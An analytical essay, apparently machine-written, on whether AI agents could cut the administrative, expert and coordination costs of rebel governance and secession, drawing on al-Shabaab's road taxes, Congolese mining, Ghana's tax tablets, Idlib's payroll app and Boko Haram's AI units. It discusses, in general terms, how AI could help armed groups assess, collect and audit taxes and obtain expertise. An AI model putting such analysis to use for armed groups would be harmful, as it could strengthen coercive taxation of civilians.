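# AI and the Organisational Costs of Rebel Governance and Secession

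## What rebel governments and secessionists have to organise

Rebel governance is what an armed group fighting a state does to regulate and serve the civilians it rules or influences. It ranges from a checkpoint toll and a curfew to a parallel state with courts, schools, clinics and a tax office. In *Ruling Rebellions*, Loyle, Braithwaite and colleagues divide the work into making rules, enforcing them, and providing goods and services, and they note that groups differ widely in how much they take on. The Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda did little to govern civilians. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), who fought for a separate Tamil state in Sri Lanka, set themselves up as a political authority and looked for chances to show both Tamils and foreigners that they could govern.

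Any group that does this has organisational costs, meaning the money, time, skilled staff and risk needed to coordinate, administer and supervise people. Somebody has to keep the tax register, pay the teachers, read complaints and check that the district commander is not pocketing the road tolls. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision, can now do part of that work. The question is whether they reduce these costs enough for more armed groups and separatist movements to govern, and whether more states would then lose territory.

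AI agents have only recently become capable enough to raise this question. In the autumn of 2025 they failed at nearly every professional job that testers gave them, and a year later the best of them complete a large minority. Field researchers have also begun to study how armed groups themselves use AI, including in the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. Modern states rule partly because they have clerks, lawyers and engineers and their challengers mostly do not, so the worry is that this advantage could shrink if AI can do such work for anyone. That may be right, but it rests on the assumption that a shortage of skilled staff is what stops rebels from ruling, which evidence from past civil wars can test.

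State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions through taxation, administration, courts and coercion. Secession is the withdrawal of a territory from an existing state (its home state) to form a new one. Many rebels do not seek secession. The Taliban fought to rule all of Afghanistan, whereas the LTTE fought to secede from Sri Lanka. Some secessionists never take up arms. A de facto state is a territory that governs itself for years without wide international recognition, as Transnistria has since it broke away from Moldova in the early 1990s. Recognition means that other governments accept the territory as a sovereign state. State fragmentation is a state's loss of rule over part of its territory, whether to rebels, a de facto state or a recognised new state.

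### Administration, expertise and coordination

Organisational costs come in three kinds. Administration is the routine handling of records, money and permissions. Expertise is what trained people know, such as law, medicine, accounting and how to keep a water plant running. Coordination is getting many people to act on one plan, which includes monitoring them as they do it.

A rebel court needs administrators, legal expertise and a way to supervise its judges. A clerk registers the complaint, sets the date and files the judgment. Somebody has to know the law or write it. Loyle and colleagues recount that the Maoists in Nepal's civil war had a legal practitioner lead their legal department and draft laws for the areas they took from the state. The leadership then has to make sure that distant judges apply those laws and do not sell verdicts. Economists call this last difficulty an agency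 problem, meaning the loss that arises when subordinates have their own aims and leaders cannot fully observe them. Groups that never solve it frighten civilians, as the rebel movement Renamo did in Mozambique because it had no consistent way of dealing with misconduct.

But the court also needs things that no office can produce. It needs fighters to force the loser to hand over the disputed field if he refuses. It needs territorial control, meaning that the group can keep its rival's forces out of an area and operate there openly. Without that control, the judge has to hide. The court also works far better with legitimacy, the belief among civilians that a ruler has a right to be obeyed, apart from fear or payment. There are several competing theories about why civilians hold that belief. Finally, the winner's new land title counts for little at a foreign bank until other governments recognise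 the authority that issued it.

These four inputs, fighters, territory, legitimacy and recognition, are connected to the organisational ones, and territory is the clearest case. Groups often capture a place before they govern it, but governing can also come first and help them gain control. The Taliban frequently governed villages before they controlled them, as Loyle and colleagues point out, because the threat of later punishment made people comply. The Eritrean People's Liberation Front ran an education programme in refugee camps in Sudan, a country it had no quarrel with. A technology that makes governing easier could therefore in principle help a group gain territory too, though only if the villagers already expect its fighters to arrive.

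### The scarcest input sets the limit

A binding constraint is the scarcest input, the one that sets the limit on what a group can do. Easing any other input changes little. A made-up movement shows why. Suppose it governs a village when one clerk keeps the village's registers and ten fighters keep the army out and make rulings stick. With C clerks and F fighters, the number of villages it governs is

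V = min(C, F/10)

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Give the movement 20 clerks and 100 fighters. It has clerks enough for 20 villages and fighters enough for 10, so it governs 10. Now an AI system doubles its clerical capacity to 40. It still governs 10. Had it doubled its fighters instead, it would govern 20.

Under the same formula, clerks can be the limit instead of fighters. A movement with 5 clerks and 100 fighters governs 5 villages, and doubling its clerks would let it govern 10. Which of the two is the limit depends on the group and can change within one war. A guerrilla band short of rifles may advance suddenly and become an army that holds a city but has nobody who can run the payroll.

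Real inputs can also substitute for one another a little, which the formula does not allow. If software does all the clerical work, the movement with 20 clerks and 100 fighters can arm its clerks, which gives it 120 fighters and lets it govern 12 villages. This gain is much smaller than "doubling the civil service" would suggest. Similarly, wages saved on book-keepers can pay recruits.

The government also adapts. Suppose it uses the same technology to find rebels faster, so that holding a village takes 15 fighters instead of 10. The movement's 100 fighters can then hold only 6 villages instead of 10, however well it keeps its records.

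So three questions decide how much AI agents could change any given task of ruling:

1. Is the task information work, something that consists of reading, writing, calculating and deciding on the basis of records?
2. Is it the binding constraint for the group in question?
3. Does the opposing government gain as much from the same tools?

AI is likely to have a large effect on a task only if the task is information work, it is the binding constraint on the group, and the government does not gain more from AI than the group does. Book-keeping is information work, and a group that cannot keep books may gain a lot from AI, unless the government, which has far more books to keep, gains more. A group that already keeps decent books gains little from better ones.

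### How many armed groups govern

Rebel groups commonly create governing institutions. *What is rebel governance?* (Albert 2022) introduced the Rebel Quasi-State Institutions dataset, which covers 235 rebel groups between 1945 and 2012 and records which of 25 governing institutions each group had in each year of its existence. Nearly 64% of the groups created at least one. The rest created none, though many of them fought for years.

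The commonest institution in the dataset is taxation of civilians, according to Bandula-Irwin, Gallien and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Greed*. Elections are near the other end. Loken (2024), in *Women, Gender, and Rebel Governance during Civil Wars*, took eight of Albert's institutions and modelled how they vary with women's participation in 194 rebel groups. Her coefficients convert into rough frequencies for four of them:

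| Institution | Groups without a women's non-combat wing | Groups with one |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling for civilians | 22% | 53% |
| Health services | 19% | 45% |
| Food, money or other aid | 10% | 27% |
| Elections with civilian voters | 6% | 24% |

Elections come last in both columns, probably because a group that holds one can lose it, or at least lose some control over who governs locally. Cost doesn't seem to explain the ranking. A village election needs a list of voters, some paper and a few people to count the votes, while a health service needs nurses, drugs and buildings, yet far more groups run health services. Making the voter list cheaper to compile would not remove the risk of losing control.

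Rebel groups that set up one institution also tend to set up others. In Loken's sample, the correlation between schooling and health care is 0.70, where 1 would mean that the two always go together, and the correlation between policing and courts is the same. Schooling and diplomacy are only weakly correlated, at 0.26. These correlations fit two explanations. A group that has the staff for one service may be able to provide another as well, or groups that want to remake society may want all of these institutions at once.

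These numbers record only whether each institution is present or absent. Schooling has to include basic skills and not only political lessons, and a court has to have jurisdiction over civilians' disputes, but beyond such thresholds a single village school counts as much as an education ministry. AI agents would presumably do more to expand and improve institutions than to bring them into existence, and a yes-or-no measure doesn't capture differences in size or quality.

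### Whether cost is what holds groups back

Most research on rebel governance is based on the assumption that governing is worth the effort for rebels. They first put resources into building institutions, and civilians who like the result give them food, information and recruits in return. If so, any group that can govern will do it, and a group that does not govern must lack the means. Reducing the resources needed for administration would then produce more rebel governments more or less automatically.

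In *Rebel governance: military boon or military bust?*, Stewart (2020) tested that assumption by statistically comparing the services rebel groups provided, which she compiled in an original dataset, with the groups' military strength. She found either no relationship or, in some analyses, a statistically significant negative one. She then used short case studies, based on primary and secondary sources, to work out why.

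The explanation is that institutions remain costly after they are built. Some programmes bring in recruits and resources, but others carry enforcement and political costs that exceed what the group gets back from civilians. *Governing for Revolution* (Stewart, 2021) sorts these costs by how intensive and how extensive governance is. Governance is more intensive when it disrupts the way people live. Market rules, courts, clinics, public works and ordinary schooling are less disruptive than new roles for women, new political institutions and land reform. Governance is more extensive when it reaches people who do not support the group. A wide reach may attract recruits, but it also invites free riding, because a family that can use the clinic whether or not its son enlists has less reason to let him go. It is also expensive. Al-Qaeda operatives in Yemen put the cost of governing one town in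 the millions of dollars, and the Islamic State had to raise taxes to keep its services going as the war against it intensified.

Amílcar Cabral, who led the independence movement in Guinea-Bissau and Cape Verde, knew that his political commissars would meet sceptical or hostile local notables, so he rehearsed these meetings with the commissars before sending them out. An AI system could play the notable in such a rehearsal, but it could not make the real one give way.

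The association between weakness and governing does not show that governing makes groups weak, since weak groups may govern because they depend on civilians for food and shelter. Albert re-examined the relationship with her own data and found that the direction of the correlation with strength varies by institution, so an overall average can hide effects that cancel out. She also found that timing matters. After the Cold War, rebel armies became more conventionally capable and rebel institutions became more common, so an analysis that ignores the period can mislead. Even with these limits, the findings show no general military benefit from governing that easier administration would increase.

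Three rebel forces held the Syrian city of Raqqa in turn within a few years, and they made different choices about how to govern it. The Free Syrian Army (FSA), a loose collection of fighters including many army defectors, governed very little and concentrated on the front. Nearly thirty-five civil-society organisations formed within a few months and ran the city, and residents chose a local council. The Islamic State then took over and within three months had made water, electricity and bread readily available, with an electricity office, a post office, a consumer protection office and a complaints office. In 2017 the Syrian Democratic Forces, dominated by a leftist Kurdish militia, captured the city and built nearly the same set of institutions, but with quite different content. Stewart stresses that all three forces were well resourced and controlled the same place and people. The FSA,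 which governed least, was the most popular. The other two provoked resentment and sometimes resistance with their more ambitious governments, but persisted with them.

A sceptic could say that the FSA's restraint was partly incapacity, since it was also the most decentralised of the three. The two Eritrean movements that fought Ethiopia make a cleaner comparison. Katherine Sawyer, reviewing Stewart's book in *Roundtable 14-6* (Thomas, Lee and colleagues, 2022), notes that the Eritrean Liberation Front and the Eritrean People's Liberation Front had similar constraints, army sizes and ideologies, and even shared some members. The People's Liberation Front governed more widely and more intrusively. Stewart argues that it did so because it wanted to change more, particularly the standing of women and the ethnic hierarchy, and that groups with such aims copied the Chinese Communists, who had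 governed intensively during their own war and won.

Paul Staniland, another reviewer in the same roundtable, makes the good objection that Stewart's scale for ranking groups' goals includes elements of how they govern, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. He also doubts that rebels needed a Chinese example, since anti-Japanese insurgents in the Philippines, Malaya and Burma were already doing something like governing before the Communists had won in China. Neither objection is a reason to return to cost as the main explanation. Staniland concludes from the book that a group may do better by choosing not to govern in some respects.

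*The Determinants of Insurgent Gender Governance* (Devereaux 2025) examined 137 armed groups that fought between 1950 and 2019 and found that 40% regulated civilians' gender customs, making the practice about as widespread as taxation or basic security. Devereaux argues that groups do this to reshape local power relations. They do so even though these rules are among the most likely to provoke a backlash. Some groups also collect taxes that may lose money. Bandula-Irwin and colleagues cite the small sums that the Taliban collected from households for electricity. The Taliban set these charges by what they thought fair, and the money did not necessarily cover the cost of producing the electricity.

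Resources still affect whether a group governs. Adrian Florea, a political scientist at the University of Glasgow, studied separatists who run de facto states and found them more likely to provide governance when they receive military support from abroad and when they have held their territory for a long time. Both findings are consistent with the idea that governing takes resources and that groups do more of it when they have them. But he also found them less likely to govern when they have minerals that are easy to loot. Such groups have money but lack a reason to seek the support of the people who live there.

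The difficulty of administration therefore holds back some groups and not others. Making it easier would not have helped the Lord's Resistance Army, and the FSA in Raqqa may not have wanted an administration at all. AI is more likely to matter for groups with large plans and too few trained people. It would reduce their clerical and technical work, but not the resistance they face from angry civilians.

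### What AI agents can do in late 2026

The size of those savings could vary with what AI agents can do, which has changed fast. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects that clients paid people to do, and measures how often an agent's finished work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page on its most capable general-release model. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. The page also describes agents that work for days on an ill-defined engineering problem and direct hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand.

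This covers much of the administration a would-be government needs and a fair part of the expertise, but it falls well short of a civil service. An agent that succeeds on 41% of projects still fails on most of them. A freelance client can reject a bad result, but a movement with no accountants has nobody to notice that its accounts are wrong. The projects can also be done remotely on a computer, so the test leaves out work such as going out to measure a field or persuading a frightened witness to talk.

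Price is hardly an obstacle. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and $40 for every million it writes. Updating one household's tax record would cost just under three cents if the model read 1,000 tokens and wrote 500. Updating the records for a district of 10,000 households would cost about $280.

Access is a bigger problem. An armed group under sanctions cannot count on using the strongest models, because they run on their developers' servers and a developer can cut a user off or be forced to cut everyone off. Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 model after launching it in June 2026, and later restored it. According to an analysis that Lawfare published in October, the US Commerce Department had used export controls to force the suspension.

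The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy from abroad. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading hosted ones, which is a large gap at the present pace of progress. The previous version of Fable, for example, scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, less than half the current version's score. The larger open-weight models also need costly servers, steady electricity and someone who can keep the machines running, and government aircraft may be able to reach the site.

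## Tax, payroll and record-keeping

Taxation is a good first test of whether cheaper clerical work changes what rebels can do. It pays for most of their other institutions, and it involves lists, rates, receipts and sums, which suit AI agents. Bandula-Irwin and colleagues reviewed the practices of 41 armed groups and point out that taxing people takes an enormous amount of information about where they live, what they earn and who is exempt, and that more complex taxes need more of it. A group short of information can gather more or choose taxes that need very little.

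### One truck, from registration to payroll

Al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that dominates much of rural southern Somalia, has mostly chosen simple taxes. In *Terror and Taxes*, Bahadur (2022) analysed 821 receipts that the group's officials issued to 19 commercial drivers between 2015 and 2021. These receipts make it possible to trace payments from the road to the treasury.

To tax a truck, al-Shabaab has to know that the truck exists and who owns it. Owners mostly supply this information themselves by registering new vehicles with the group, for a fee of between $100 and $500. Bahadur's field researcher paid $300 to register a saloon car. Keeping the list of vehicles is clerical work, but owners register because they fear what happens to those who don't.

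An official then assesses what the truck owes, mainly from its size and route, with little regard to its cargo. Between the port of Kismayo and the Kenyan border, light and medium trucks paid $90 to use the road and $180 for their goods, whatever the goods were, in virtually all of Bahadur's 184 receipts for such trucks. The heaviest trucks paid $450 for the road and $975 for their goods. Flat rates save the official from unloading the truck, and drivers like them partly because they know the price in advance. An AI system could read a cargo list and set rates that varied with the cargo, but somebody would still have to check the list against the actual cargo, and drivers and officials would have more to haggle over.

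A trader's income is harder to assess than a truck. PJ Media's *How Al-Shabaab Funds Terror with Far-Reaching System of Tax Collection* (2018) quotes researchers on how the group estimates it. The finance office asks the owner of a cargo for his annual revenue and impounds the shipment if the answer is ridiculously low. If the answer is plausible, the office assumes that the true figure is up to three times as high and takes 2.5% of that, so a trader who reports $20,000 could pay $1,500 instead of $500. PJ Media is a weak source on Somali finance, but the method makes sense for an office that can't see the trader's books and can seize his goods. An AI system with a few years of receipts could estimate his turnover much more accurately.

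A driver pays al-Shabaab in cash at a checkpoint and gets a receipt that lets him through the remaining checkpoints without paying again. If he refuses or takes another road, the group may fine him double, sometimes notifying him by text message, or summon him to one of its courts. In June 2018 it killed six civilians and burned 11 vehicles over unpaid taxes. Bahadur judges such violence relatively rare, because the threat is enough to keep the cost of collection low. Software could send the text messages, but drivers obey them because they fear such attacks.

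The records are poor. Officials misspell names, leave fields blank, write illegibly and issue receipts out of order. One collector, who signed himself Munasir, issued number 104600 in September 2020 and number 104572 the following June. Bahadur had hoped to use the numbering to estimate the group's total revenue, but had to give up. There may be an innocent explanation, such as several receipt books in use at once, but AI could keep better records. A model that reads handwriting could use phone photos to match each receipt to a registered vehicle and flag the gaps.

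It is less clear that better records would bring in much more money. Al-Shabaab already takes in about $100 million a year, against roughly $250 million for Somalia's federal government, according to estimates published on ReliefWeb. Each post also has little paperwork to process. Bahadur's observers counted 88 trucks heading for one checkpoint in a week, worth about $61,000 in tax, or some 13 trucks a day at nearly $700 each. An AI system could handle the paperwork for a few cents a truck, but a clerk could easily do it by hand for so few trucks.

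Al-Shabaab's leaders can't watch dozens of checkpoints, so a unit inside the group's security service issues the blank receipt books and checks the collectors' accounts. A collector who embezzles may be punished as severely as a driver who refuses to pay. AI could compare receipts with traffic and find shortfalls sooner. Bahadur's team made a rough version of this comparison, which depended on two people standing and counting trucks. A leader would also have to rule on some discrepancies. One driver with a brother in the group's military wing paid $52.50 and $120 instead of $90 and $180, and at least three collectors gave him the discount. An audit program would flag this discount, which was probably a favour, as a loss.

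The last step is spending. Bandula-Irwin and colleagues report that Al-Shabaab's first priority is to pay its fighters and administrators so that they stay loyal. Regular payments to hundreds of officials have raised its costs. Deciding who should be on the payroll is a political choice, unlike the clerical work of calculating it. Sheikh Fuad, the first head of the office that collects the group's religious tax in livestock and crops, gave everything he collected to the poor. The leadership promptly dismissed him, according to Hiraal Institute's *The AS Finance System*.

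The Taliban built a similar tax system before they took Kabul in 2021. Asia Times' *How the Taliban taxed its way to power* (2022) reports that truck drivers received receipts with the Taliban logo, price lists circulated on official paper, and people who felt overcharged could complain. One driver said that with the government, by contrast, he had to pay a bribe in order to pay his tax. A World Bank survey cited in The Friday Times' *Taliban collected more tax revenue than Karzai, Ghani govts* found that 62% of businesses bribed tax collectors and 82% bribed customs officials before the takeover, and that both figures fell to 8% under the Taliban. The old government surely had more clerks and computers than the insurgents, but it couldn't make its collectors hand over the money.

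*Living with the Taleban (2)* reports that in Nad Ali, a district of Helmand province, the Taliban collected their harvest tax systematically on opium poppy but unevenly on less lucrative crops, and that farmers sometimes asked for an exemption after a bad harvest. Cheaper record-keeping might make the smaller payments worth collecting, but someone would still have to judge whether a harvest had really failed.

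### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

How much an armed group can tax depends a good deal on how easily people can hide what they produce. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, tested this with two minerals from the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. A miner may dig up to 50 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in sacks. A miner's daily output of gold weighs between 0.1 and 10 grams, and he can hide it in his clothes or swallow it.

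Coltan and gold each had a price boom that Congolese armed groups did not cause. In 2000 electronics firms rushed to buy coltan ahead of the launch of Sony's PlayStation 2, and the price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Gold rose sharply after 2006, when investors wanted a safe asset. If armed groups respond to what they can see, only the coltan boom should draw them to the mines.

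No government had statistics on any of this, so surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and their 411 mines, year by year from 1995, from what residents remembered. They spent a week in each village, trained local "history specialists", interviewed households separately and then confronted the two accounts with each other. Sánchez de la Sierra fitted the results to the equation

Y(j,t) = a(j) + b(t) + g₁·C(j)·p₁(t) + g₂·G(j)·p₂(t) + e(j,t)

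Y is 1 if a given institution, say a customs tax at the mine, existed in municipality j in year t, and 0 if it did not. C and G mark municipalities that have coltan or gold, and p₁ and p₂ are the logarithms of the two minerals' prices in the United States. The term a(j) absorbs whatever is permanent about a place, b(t) absorbs whatever affected the whole region in a given year, and e is what remains unexplained. The coefficients g₁ and g₂ therefore measure how much likelier the institution became in coltan or gold areas as the price rose. Doubling a price adds 0.69 to its logarithm, so a coefficient of 0.07 means an increase of about five percentage points. Converted in this way, the main estimates are:

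| Institution | Coltan price doubles | Gold price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Customs tax on output at the mine | +4 points | no clear effect |
| Armed group in sole control of the mine | +5 points | no clear effect |
| Fee for permission to work at the mine | no clear effect | +3 points (weak evidence) |
| Armed group in sole control of the village | no clear effect | +8 points |
| Tax administration in the village | −3 points | +5 points |

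When coltan became valuable, armed groups settled at the mines and taxed the sacks on their way out. The boom also led groups to dismantle administrations they already had in the villages. When gold became valuable, they settled instead in the villages where miners' families spent the proceeds, and built an administration there to tax market sales.

This dismantling is some evidence against the idea that rebels lack only clerks. When Sánchez de la Sierra compared each group only with itself over time, both effects on administration became stronger. Groups that knew how to run a tax office gave it up once a roadblock paid better. But this could also support the idea, because groups might have kept the tax office alongside the roadblock if it had cost almost nothing to run. The estimates can't settle which reading is right, because they don't show whether the groups were saving on clerks or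 on armed men.

The study relies on memories of events a decade old, which are imprecise even after cross-checking. Its armed actors include Congolese army units that ran illegal rackets, and these units account for much of the move into gold villages. The growth of tax administration, however, came from the other groups and does not appear when only the army units are counted.

Better records would not directly reveal gold that miners hide, for instance by swallowing it, because nobody records it. But an AI system could estimate output from indirect evidence such as the number of miners at work, traders' purchases and market takings. This would help a group set its permit fees and market taxes closer to what people can bear.

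Even those taxes need fairly little paperwork. The NDC-R, a Congolese armed group that Sánchez de la Sierra describes, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It ran a census in each village, collected a monthly poll tax, issued tax tokens and carried out audits. The average village had about 356 taxpayers, few enough to list in a school notebook. The group had one member for every 16 people it taxed. Software might reduce the number of administrators, but most members were presumably there to hold the villages.

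The group also has to expect to stay. A tax register has no value to a group that will be gone next month, and the army may capture the register. In *On the Ends of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues found that when an international military operation made regular taxation of some Congolese villages permanently impossible, the groups that had taxed, administered and protected those villages turned to plundering them.

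### Tablets for tax collectors in Ghana

The closest thing to a measurement of how much software adds to tax collection comes from governments. *Technology and Tax Capacity* (Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) began with a census of all 216 local governments in Ghana. The average government delivered 43% of its property tax bills, largely because only about one property in four had an official address. Collectors' salaries came to 64% of what they collected.

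They then ran a trial in Madina, a municipality in the Greater Accra region. They gave 56 collectors about 135 bills each and six weeks to deliver them and collect the money. A random half also got a tablet with navigation and a map of every property. Both halves earned the same base salary and 8% commission.

Collectors with tablets delivered 27% more bills than those without, about 102 each against 81, and collected 103% more revenue, 1,685 cedis each against 829. If the tablets had only increased the number of bills, with revenue per bill unchanged, revenue would have risen by roughly 220 cedis per collector. Dzansi and colleagues think the other 630 or so came from learning. Collectors who spent less time finding their way could go back to households, find out who had cash and when, and concentrate on those. In surveys, the tablet group reported knowing more about this as the weeks went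 by, and the households that paid them had higher incomes and more cash available than those that did not.

This suggests that technology can help more than the simple binding-constraint formula implies. *Technology and Tax Capacity* stresses in a later abstract that a tool meant to relax one constraint also relaxed others, because its users changed how they worked. An armed group could see the same effect if its collectors are short of time. The sample of 56 collectors in one town is small, but a 2019 pilot had similar results, with 32% more bills delivered and 79% more revenue.

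The tablets also made households more likely to report that collectors took bribes, and the increase was concentrated among poorer households. Helping collectors find people faster can also help them extort bribes. Dzansi and colleagues found no change in whether residents thought the government could catch and punish people who didn't pay. They note the same combination of more tax, more bribes and unchanged attitudes in earlier work, including a property-tax trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo by Balan, Bergeron and colleagues. In that trial, city chiefs collected the tax instead of state agents and used what they already knew about their neighbours.

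The tablet was only a map and a database, whereas an AI agent could also draft the bills, schedule the visits and predict who will pay. But much of the gain in Madina came from people who knocked on doors and remembered what they learned, and an agent would have to get that information from them. An agent would also help most with taxes like Madina's, where collectors have to find each house. Al-Shabaab has largely avoided relying on such taxes, and on the Kismayo road trucks drive up to its collectors. A group that wanted to tax every household in a town without street addresses would be in much the same position as Madina, except that it could threaten people more credibly than a municipality that rarely goes to court.

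### Idlib's payroll app

Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist armed group, ruled Idlib in north-west Syria through a civilian administration called the Salvation Government. A payment app, Sham Cash, launched in July 2024 to pay the administration's employees. Ebrahim (2025) traces the app's later spread in *How HTS-Affiliated Institutions Expanded Across Syrian Provinces*. It opened to the public and began handling money transfers, bills, sanitation fees and electricity credit. In December 2024 an HTS-led offensive overthrew Bashar al-Assad, and HTS's leader, Ahmad al-Sharaa, became head of the national government. The finance ministry then adopted Sham Cash to pay public-sector salaries, and the state grain corporation used it to buy wheat from farmers.

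Within about a year, an app built for one province's payroll was paying civil servants across Syria. Software can grow this way because adding a user costs almost nothing. But the app can't have played a larger role, because the Salvation Government had run Idlib and paid its staff for years before the app existed, and Assad fell only five months after its launch.

Services that need more labour spread more slowly. Street cleaning, for example, needs drivers, sweepers and machinery in each new city. E-CLEAN, a sanitation body that began in Idlib in 2022, has worked in cities from Aleppo to Deir Ezzor since Assad fell. But the head of its Idlib branch told Ebrahim that its core operations were still in Idlib and parts of Damascus, and that most of its work elsewhere was temporary help.

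Officials carried over too, and Ebrahim describes the 23-minister cabinet as largely based on the core of the Salvation Government. Ayman al-Dasouqi, a political economist he interviewed, says the new rulers distrusted officials from Assad's time and wanted people who were both loyal and flexible. Al-Sharaa has said that the Idlib model could not be applied to all of Syria and was a stopgap until national institutions existed.

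Sham Cash also shows how a payroll system can become a means of control. The economist Mulham al-Jazmati warns that the app's central server can decrypt all user data, that outsiders do not know who developed the app, and that the central bank does not supervise it. Whoever runs the app could track what people spend, freeze a critic's account or reward an ally. Employees who might prefer cash have little choice if their salaries arrive through the app.

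Afghanistan went through a similar transition with much less technology. In the first nine months of 2022 the Taliban government collected the equivalent of $1.5 billion, broadly in line with the last full year of the government it had overthrown, according to World Bank figures in Al-Monitor (2023). About 60% of its revenue came from customs, and at the Torkham crossing truckers were still exchanging rubber-stamped paperwork for cash. The Taliban already had experience of collecting revenue. Mansfield (2022) found that the new head of the economic commission in Nimroz province had held the equivalent post during the insurgency, when his commission was responsible for an estimated $100 million a year in duties from two checkpoints.

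Such inheritances may be fairly common. *The Legacy of Rebel Taxation on Post-Conflict Fiscal Capacity* (Arroyo Petro, Bove and colleagues, 2026) compared African countries that emerged from civil war between 2000 and 2015. Governments collected more tax as a share of national income where rebels had taxed during the war, and the association was strongest where neither side had won outright. Arroyo Petro and colleagues suggest that the new governments took over taxpayer records, procedures and some of the rebels' collectors. If so, better wartime records would also have some value after the war. But the finding is a correlation, and rebels who managed to tax may have operated in places that were already easier to tax.

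Emily Thomas (2022), in *Insurgent Rulers in the Age of the Internet*, studied how Syrian armed groups governed online, including through fundraising, recruitment and propaganda. She expected online governance to bring the same benefits as governing on the ground while using fewer resources. Neither her statistical analysis nor her case study of HTS supported this. The groups' initial capabilities better explained how much they governed online, governed on the ground and coerced civilians. This is an undergraduate thesis on a single war, and it is about the internet rather than AI agents, so it should carry little weight. But it fits what happened in Idlib, where the administration was already established when the app was introduced.

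### Which steps would get cheaper

AI should save the most on taxes with many small payers. A levy on every household, market stall and minor crop in a district involves far more clerical work than a checkpoint that handles 13 trucks a day. Bandula-Irwin and colleagues mention that the Pakistani Taliban charged residents $2 a month. At the prices in the previous section, an AI system could update a household's record for about three cents, a small fraction of that charge. Visiting the household would cost far more. Collectors in Madina without a tablet reported that delivering a single bill took them an hour and a half, which is too long for any group to spend every month to collect $2.

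Where people have mobile money, phone payments could remove many of those visits, and AI could send the demands, match the payments and list who hasn't paid. Assessment and auditing would also improve, because both consist largely of comparing sets of figures. However, errors would matter more than in most offices. An agent that confuses two drivers with similar names could get the wrong one fined at double the rate or punished more severely. Such errors would also make charges less predictable, and predictability is why drivers prefer al-Shabaab's checkpoints.

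Once a rebel group has a list of people who haven't paid, someone still has to go to the house or stop the truck, and the people he confronts have to believe that he can come back. For a group that already has such men in every village, AI could turn a rough tax on trade into a broader tax on households within a few months. A group without them would have an accurate list but little means of collecting the money.

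## Expertise and public services

A rebel movement can teach a literate recruit to write tax receipts in a week or two, but clinics, courts and waterworks need people with years of training, such as surgeons. These are often the hardest staff for a rebel government to find and keep.

Rebel groups struggle to train their own professionals. A medical degree takes five or six years, and few groups can count on holding a town for that long, let alone one with a medical school. Professionals can also leave more easily than most people, because their skills earn money elsewhere. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, many IT specialists moved abroad or to the Thai border, as Kyaw Lwin and Myat Su Thwe report in *Digital governance in exile* (2025). Some still helped the opposition's government, but often part-time or as volunteers, and many struggled to earn enough to live on. Any employer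 with money, including the government they oppose, can hire such people away.

Professionals who stay are easy targets. A village may have two hundred farmers but only one nurse, so the army can close its clinic by arresting or killing her. Myanmar's army has threatened teachers and parents with prosecution under a counter-terrorism law for supporting opposition schools, and many teachers have gone into hiding.

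A group is less likely to lose an open-weight AI model in this way. It can copy the model onto fifty laptops, and if the army captures one, the other forty-nine still work.

### What a model can supply

A professional's work combines hands-on skill, equipment, the authority to decide, and written knowledge that a textbook, manual or statute could contain. AI models learn from a large share of the world's published text, so they can supply most of this written knowledge on demand and adapt it to a particular case.

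During a long labour, an AI model can list the signs that the baby is stuck and explain what to do about each. But the midwife has to feel how the baby is lying, a skill she learned by attending births with someone more experienced. A caesarean requires a surgeon, an anaesthetic, clean instruments and possibly blood. Somebody also has to have the authority to send the only ambulance through a checkpoint at night.

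Written knowledge was becoming easier to get long before AI. Village health workers have used David Werner's handbook *Where There Is No Doctor* since the 1970s, and anyone can carry a copy into a rebel area. Unlike a book, an AI model lets a health worker describe her patient and ask follow-up questions.

How useful an AI model's answer is depends on what the user can tell it. A nurse can take a blood pressure, describe a lump and notice that a child is breathing too fast, whereas an untrained helper may not be able to do any of these. AI should therefore help most where a group has many people with some training, such as nurses, paralegals and pump mechanics, but few senior people to advise them.

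### Boko Haram's AI units

The best evidence on an armed group using AI for expertise comes from north-east Nigeria, where the Boko Haram insurgency has fought the state since 2009. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published a study of both in July 2026, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the study is based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine.

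Both factions set up specialist AI units behind the front line. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts their size at five to 20 people. Members query the models, turn the answers into advice for the chain of command, and train commanders. They also manage accounts and paid subscriptions on several services. The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

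Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. They passed their questions up to a commander or a member of the unit, who asked the model and sent the answer back down. According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), leaders wanted to keep oversight, which suggests that they did not fully trust their own men with the tools. The arrangement also causes delays, because every question has to wait for one of a few approved users.

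Foreign operatives trained ISWAP members in person to use AI chatbots several times between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together some 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. Chow reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (2026) that a former commander remembered dozens of members around a big screen while outsiders they called "the white guys" explained the chatbots. He saw OpenAI's logo there for the first time. The Islamic State also provided laptops and paid subscriptions, and trainers gave follow-up help. JAS members said their training came through different jihadist contacts.

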